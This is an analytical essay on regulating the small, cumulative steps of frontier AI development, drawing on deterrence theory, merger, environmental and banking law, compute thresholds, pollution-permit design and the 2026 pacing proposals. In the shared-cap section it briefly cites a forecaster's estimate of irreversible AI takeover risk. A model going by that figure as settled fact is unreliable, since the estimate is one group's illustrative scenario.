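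Altman recommends nearly the opposite, concentrating on deterrence and reversal instead of defence. He often prefers a tripwire, a small force whose presence makes an attack likely to bring in a stronger power, as in West Berlin during the Cold War. But he warns that placing one can itself be a provocation. The two disagree partly because defending every place a challenger might take is expensive. Maass admits that states use salami tactics mostly where their opponent's interests are peripheral, so the opponent may not want to pay for denial.

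Denial may suit AI better than it suits remote islands. If software companies repair the flaws that a new model can find before criminals get access to it, they limit the damage from every developer's model at once, and the regulator doesn't have to decide which release went too far. Suppose better defences cut the loss in the earlier illustration from 50 to 20, with the danger equally likely at any of the ten steps. Responding then breaks even at the seventh step and is worthwhile only from the eighth, so the deterrer can leave more of the early releases alone. However, the companies whose models make the repairs necessary may not be the ones that pay for them.

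Reversal works best when it is quick. According to Colas in the Army War College podcast, Altman found that a vigorous military response during a fait accompli is often enough to make it fail. The equivalent for a hosted AI model is to act before customers have built their businesses around it. A regulator could approve new models for 90 days at a time, so that the developer would have to apply for renewal to keep a model on sale.

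A regulator can also bargain during this early period, while the developer is still unsure whether it will be punished. If the developer sees a 50% chance of a fine of 20, it should be willing to spend up to 10 on extra safeguards if the regulator drops the case. If nothing has happened after six months and the developer puts the chance at 10%, it will offer no more than 2. None of these forms of reversal can recover published weights, which makes denial more important for open-weight models.

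### What each deterrer can scale

Sabotage is the hardest response to fit to a small step. Suppose sabotage would do a state 30 units of harm, counting the risk of war, while the disaster it could prevent would do 40. Suppose also that the disaster is equally likely to come at any of ten steps. If it hasn't happened before the ninth step, sabotage then would prevent only 20 units of expected harm, so the state would wait for the tenth, when it would prevent 40. By then there is a 90% chance that the disaster has already happened.

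The early, limited sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is milder than destroying a data centre. But the victim decides how to react and might start a conflict even over a mild attack, so the risk may not shrink in proportion to the damage. Leaving punishment to chance doesn't easily help either, because the kind of threat Schwarz and Sonin describe has to be visible, and states tend to keep sabotage covert.

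Whether a threat works also depends on what a state demands. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues objected that a state loses about as much by stopping an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all fully automated AI research. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a state and a rival has an 80% chance of destroying it. If the rival demands an end to the whole project, the state loses 100 by obeying and 80 on average by refusing. If the rival objects only to a method worth 20, the state loses 20 by obeying, so the threat can work. This supports reserving sabotage for a few steps that are clearly dangerous.

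States also have milder tools against one another. A government can reduce chip exports by 5% or by 50%, and it can restore them if the other side changes course. A partial cut may have little effect on any one project, but it is a more believable response to a small step than an attack would be.

A regulator has the widest choice, because it can vary the size of a fine, the length of an approval and the number of people allowed to use a model. It could require staged access like the kind OpenAI chose for GPT-6 Cyber, and widen it only as the evidence improves. False alarms are still a problem, but mistakenly limiting a model for a few weeks does much less harm than mistakenly banning it. If several regulators share responsibility, they can reduce the temptation to wait for each other by agreeing beforehand which of them will act, such as the one in the developer's home jurisdiction.

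A company with a safety framework is closest to the self-torturer, because it decides on each step and collects the money. It can scale its own response by delaying a release or restricting access, but it can't credibly threaten itself with a fine. It may also have less reason than the self-torturer to stop where its plan says it should, because he feels all of his own pain, while other people bear some of the harm from a company's steps. The company could give an outside body the power to block a release, so that people who gain from the next step don't make the decision.

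## Rules that count small steps together

A deterrer can also let each small step pass and judge what the steps add up to. In a 1966 article, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn explained why this might be necessary. Kahn taught in Ithaca, New York, where the railway had been the only dependable way in and out of town in bad weather. In good weather most people drove, flew or took the bus, so the passenger trains lost money and the railway stopped running them. No traveller had chosen to do without trains. Kahn pointed out that a hundred customers who each make a small choice would not necessarily have voted for the combined result.

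Suppose a train service loses $30,000 a year, and 1,000 residents would each pay $50 a year to know that it will run in a snowstorm. Together they value that assurance at $50,000, so they would be better off keeping the service, but their only choice is whether to buy a ticket today. In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" to the salt marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. People had destroyed almost half of them in about twenty years through hundreds of small conversions that nobody had planned as a whole.

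### Four laws that add up steps

American merger rules address companies that grow by buying many small rivals. Under guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, the agencies "may examine the whole series" when a merger is one of several. If a company buys ten clinics, each with 4% of a city's patients, officials reviewing the tenth purchase can consider the combined 40%. The agencies kept the guidelines when the administration changed in 2025, but guidelines don't bind courts.

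In its best-known case of this kind, filed shortly before the final text appeared, the FTC accused U.S. Anesthesia Partners of buying up more than a dozen practices in Texas. In May 2024 a judge let the claim against the company proceed but dismissed the claims against the investment firm that had created it. Agencies also can't add up deals they never hear about. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that after Congress raised the size at which companies must report a merger, competitors merged more often in the newly exempt range.

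A companion guideline lets the agencies consider a trend towards consolidation across an industry. This comes closer to addressing collective erosion because other companies' mergers count too, but the burden falls on whichever company proposes the next merger.

Environmental review went furthest in adding up unrelated actors' steps. From 1978, US federal rules required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. Under the rules, harm could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency reviewing a tenth gas well had to count the other nine, but it only had to study the total and could still approve the well.

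Most of that duty is now gone. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its rules in 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a Utah railway, that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects before or after the one they are approving. A 1976 ruling still requires agencies to consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would affect the same region.

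US banking law is the strictest about adding up one person's steps. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must combine the deposits they know one person has made in a day. A customer could get around the daily total by spreading deposits over a week, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split them up in order to avoid a report. Ten unconnected customers who each deposit $9,000 commit no offence, because none of them is splitting up deposits to avoid a report.

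A small shop that banks $9,000 several times a week can look just like a money launderer. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of the tax authority's seizures and found that the owners had earned the money legally in about 90% of them. Two years later, Congress restricted such seizures to money from illegal sources or money used to conceal another crime.

International law lets a state use force in self-defence after an "armed attack", and the International Court of Justice has held that only grave uses of force qualify. States that suffer many small raids sometimes argue that the raids together amount to one armed attack, which is known as the "accumulation of events" argument. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the court said it had too little information to decide whether some cross-border incursions were an armed attack "singly or collectively", which left the argument open. In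 *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States relied on a series of attacks on shipping to justify destroying Iranian platforms. The court considered the incidents together and still found no armed attack, and it wasn't satisfied that Iran was responsible for them. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, it held that even if a series of raids could be added together, Congo was not responsible for them. The court has never upheld a claim of self-defence on this ground.

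| Legal model | Whose steps it adds up | What happens when the total is too high | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial acquisitions | One company's | The agencies may sue to block or undo mergers | Small deals go unreported, and courts need not follow the guidelines |
| Industry trend in mergers | Many companies' | The next merger faces more scrutiny | The latest company bears the burden |
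| Cumulative environmental effects | Many actors' | The agency must take the total into account | It could approve the project anyway, and the rules are gone |
| Splitting bank deposits | One person's | Prosecution or seizure | Innocent people can show the same pattern |
| Accumulation of events | One state's | The victim may use force | The victim must prove who was responsible |

The laws that carry a penalty mostly add up the steps of one actor, because a court can then find an intention behind the series. When several AI developers act without a common plan, no single intention lies behind their combined steps.

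### AI laws that add up compute

The EU and California both count some steps in AI development together. In July 2025 the European Commission said that a company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that adds 0.9 × 10²⁵ stays below the limit. Ten companies could each do this and together use three times the original compute without any of them becoming a provider.

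California's law counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10²⁵ has crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. The law also includes affiliates' revenue in its test for a large developer, which makes it harder to avoid that status by splitting up the company. But it doesn't combine the compute of unrelated competitors.

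Proposals in 2026 mostly addressed what to measure and did not settle which developers' steps to count. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants federal rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds would apply to each developer separately. Anthropic also wants them reviewed at least yearly, with the compute threshold eventually replaced by one based on capability.

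### Designs that would cover the field

A rule for the whole field needs a starting point that doesn't move with each release. The US Clean Air Act has used one since 1977. In areas with clean air, a state fixes a baseline when the first large new plant applies for a permit, and pollution may then rise by only a set amount. Average sulphur dioxide may rise by 20 micrograms per cubic metre in most such areas, but by only 2 in large national parks. Later plants draw on the same allowance, usually in the order they apply.

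An AI regulator could likewise compare every release with the tools available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2027. It would then see the full 63% increase in risk from the ten releases that each looked harmless compared with the one before. But a fixed baseline shows how far the field has moved, not whether blocking the latest model would help. When the regulator replaces an outdated test, it has to carry the accumulated total over to the new one, or the earlier steps will no longer count.

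The regulator can also set the threshold below the score at which it expects serious harm. Suppose that score is 65 on the hacking test, models improve by two points a month, and the regulator needs six months to act. It should allow 12 points for the delay and perhaps 9 for measurement error, which puts the threshold at 44. But the best model in the opening example already scored 45, so the regulator would have to begin by restricting a product on the market. A developer whose model scores 46 could also ask for an exception, truthfully saying that nothing terrible happens at that score, and each exception would use up some of the buffer.

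A shared cap limits the total risk directly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors could estimate each company's risk and the government could limit it. In its example, racing ahead carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and regulation could reduce this to around 40%. With three companies, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month, for a total of about 42% over 18 months if the risks are independent. If ten companies each took the same monthly risk, the total would be about 84%, and the government would have to cut each company's limit to about 0.28% a month to keep the total at 40%. The group admits that a 1% limit is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

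A regulator could review the whole field, without accusing any company, once several developers reach a set level. For example, the review might start when three companies have models that score above 50. That could happen soon after the first company passes 50, because leading companies can match one another within weeks. But the first two companies could pass 50 without triggering a review, and the third would have a reason to report a score of 49.

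### Who should pay when the cap is full

Suppose a regulator allows ten developers to add ten units of risk in total, and each wants to add two. A unit is worth 3 to a developer that releases now and 4 to one that first spends six months on testing. If they all test first and then add one unit each, each gains 4.

One simple rule penalises only the developer that goes over the cap, but it rewards speed. A developer that releases both its units at once gains 6, while one that waits may find the cap full and gain nothing. If everyone rushes, five developers release two units each and the other five release none. The average gain is then 3, which is less than if all ten had waited, and the models are tested less.

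The regulator could instead divide the penalty equally. Suppose each of the ten developers has added one unit, and the penalty is 20 for every unit above the cap. A developer that adds another unit gains 3 and pays only 2, so it adds the unit. If all ten do the same, the total penalty is 200 and each pays 20 for a gain of 3. The regulator needs a penalty above 30 per unit to stop them.

Under the remaining rule, each developer pays in proportion to what it has added. The developer that takes the extra unit holds two of the eleven units and pays 2/11 of the penalty, so a penalty above 16.5 is enough. The other nine also pay, although they stayed within their shares.

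| Who pays | Penalty needed to stop an eleventh unit | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever goes over the cap | More than 3 | Releasing early, before the cap fills |
| All ten equally | More than 30 | Adding risk while competitors share the bill |
| Each by its share | More than 16.5 | Understating one's own contribution |

Another option is to charge every developer the full amount. If each pays 4 whenever anyone adds an excess unit, nobody gains by adding one. The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed such a scheme in 1988 for water pollution, where officials can measure the total in a river but can't trace it to particular farms. It suits AI for the same reason, but it punishes careful developers for their competitors' releases.

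Charging each developer for its share seems fairest, but it depends on measuring each contribution, and tests can't reliably detect a two-point difference between models. The regulator could avoid some of the argument over shares by handing out permits in advance. But if it bases them on how much each developer has already released, developers will rush to release more before the rule takes effect. When Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, it based permits mainly on fuel use from 1985 to 1987, so companies couldn't get more permits by burning extra coal. An auction would also remove the reward for rushing, but the richest companies would probably buy most of the permits.

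### Coordinated pacing in 2026

A coordinated slowdown limits all developers at once, so nobody has to identify the one that went too far. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two depended on others.

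Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be much more useful now.

On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, outside auditors and a review by independent board members (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry. None of the four measures limits how capable the models may become or how fast the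 field moves, so the accord doesn't add up the small steps that developers take. It may still affect other companies, because voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for those who didn't sign (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

The companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI had already started giving evaluators access, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have given less than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

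On 30 November both companies had asked for more. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. If the wait applies to every company's new models, a chain in which each model helps build the next could grow by at most four to six models a year, even if different companies build them. If it applies only to a company's own models, a developer could use another company's new model immediately. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he gives no numbers.

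OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes common thresholds. It suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next in a text. Companies would need to use the same test texts to compare scores, and perplexity doesn't directly measure danger. But a shared measure would help. OpenAI says it now makes safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow similar standards.

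No law had followed by December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without new legislation or real enforcement. Others wanted more than pacing of AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

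### Objections

Competition law is the most immediate obstacle to a private agreement. American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could fall under this rule, and that the features that make a pause effective (firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for breaking the deal) would also be evidence against the companies. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because low prices would endanger the public.

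Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September that a suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow development. Current and former officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. But the government's existing guidance on sharing cybersecurity information doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on release dates, the question that matters for pacing.

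*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI researchers could forbid its members to build unsafe systems, much as medical associations set ethical rules. It claims only that there is a reasonable argument for judging such a rule on its merits. Felstead proposes a statute as a cleaner solution, because companies that obey a legal limit aren't conspiring. The antitrust objection to a cap that companies set among themselves therefore has little force against one that Congress imposes.

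A shared limit also restrains developers who did nothing wrong. This is a serious objection to fines, as the bank seizures showed. It is a weaker objection to a temporary stop on new releases, which does not imply wrongdoing, although a careful company still loses sales because of what its competitors did.

These rules may hurt small companies most. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules but that the rules don't work for the many small custom models businesses use. Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies. Such an exemption protects newcomers but can bring back the original problem. If 30 exempt developers each add 0.4 units of risk, together they add 12, more than the whole cap in the allocation example. To make room for newcomers, the sulphur dioxide programme instead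 held back just under 3% of permits for sale.

Developers abroad are the hardest to include. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. If American companies held models back for another six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. These estimates suggest that a national cap could last for months but probably not years.

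A regulator enforcing a national cap must also decide whether to count foreign models that people in the country can download. If it counts them, and foreign developers use four of the ten units, domestic companies have only six left to share. If it leaves them out, the domestic total stays within the cap while the actual risk rises above it.
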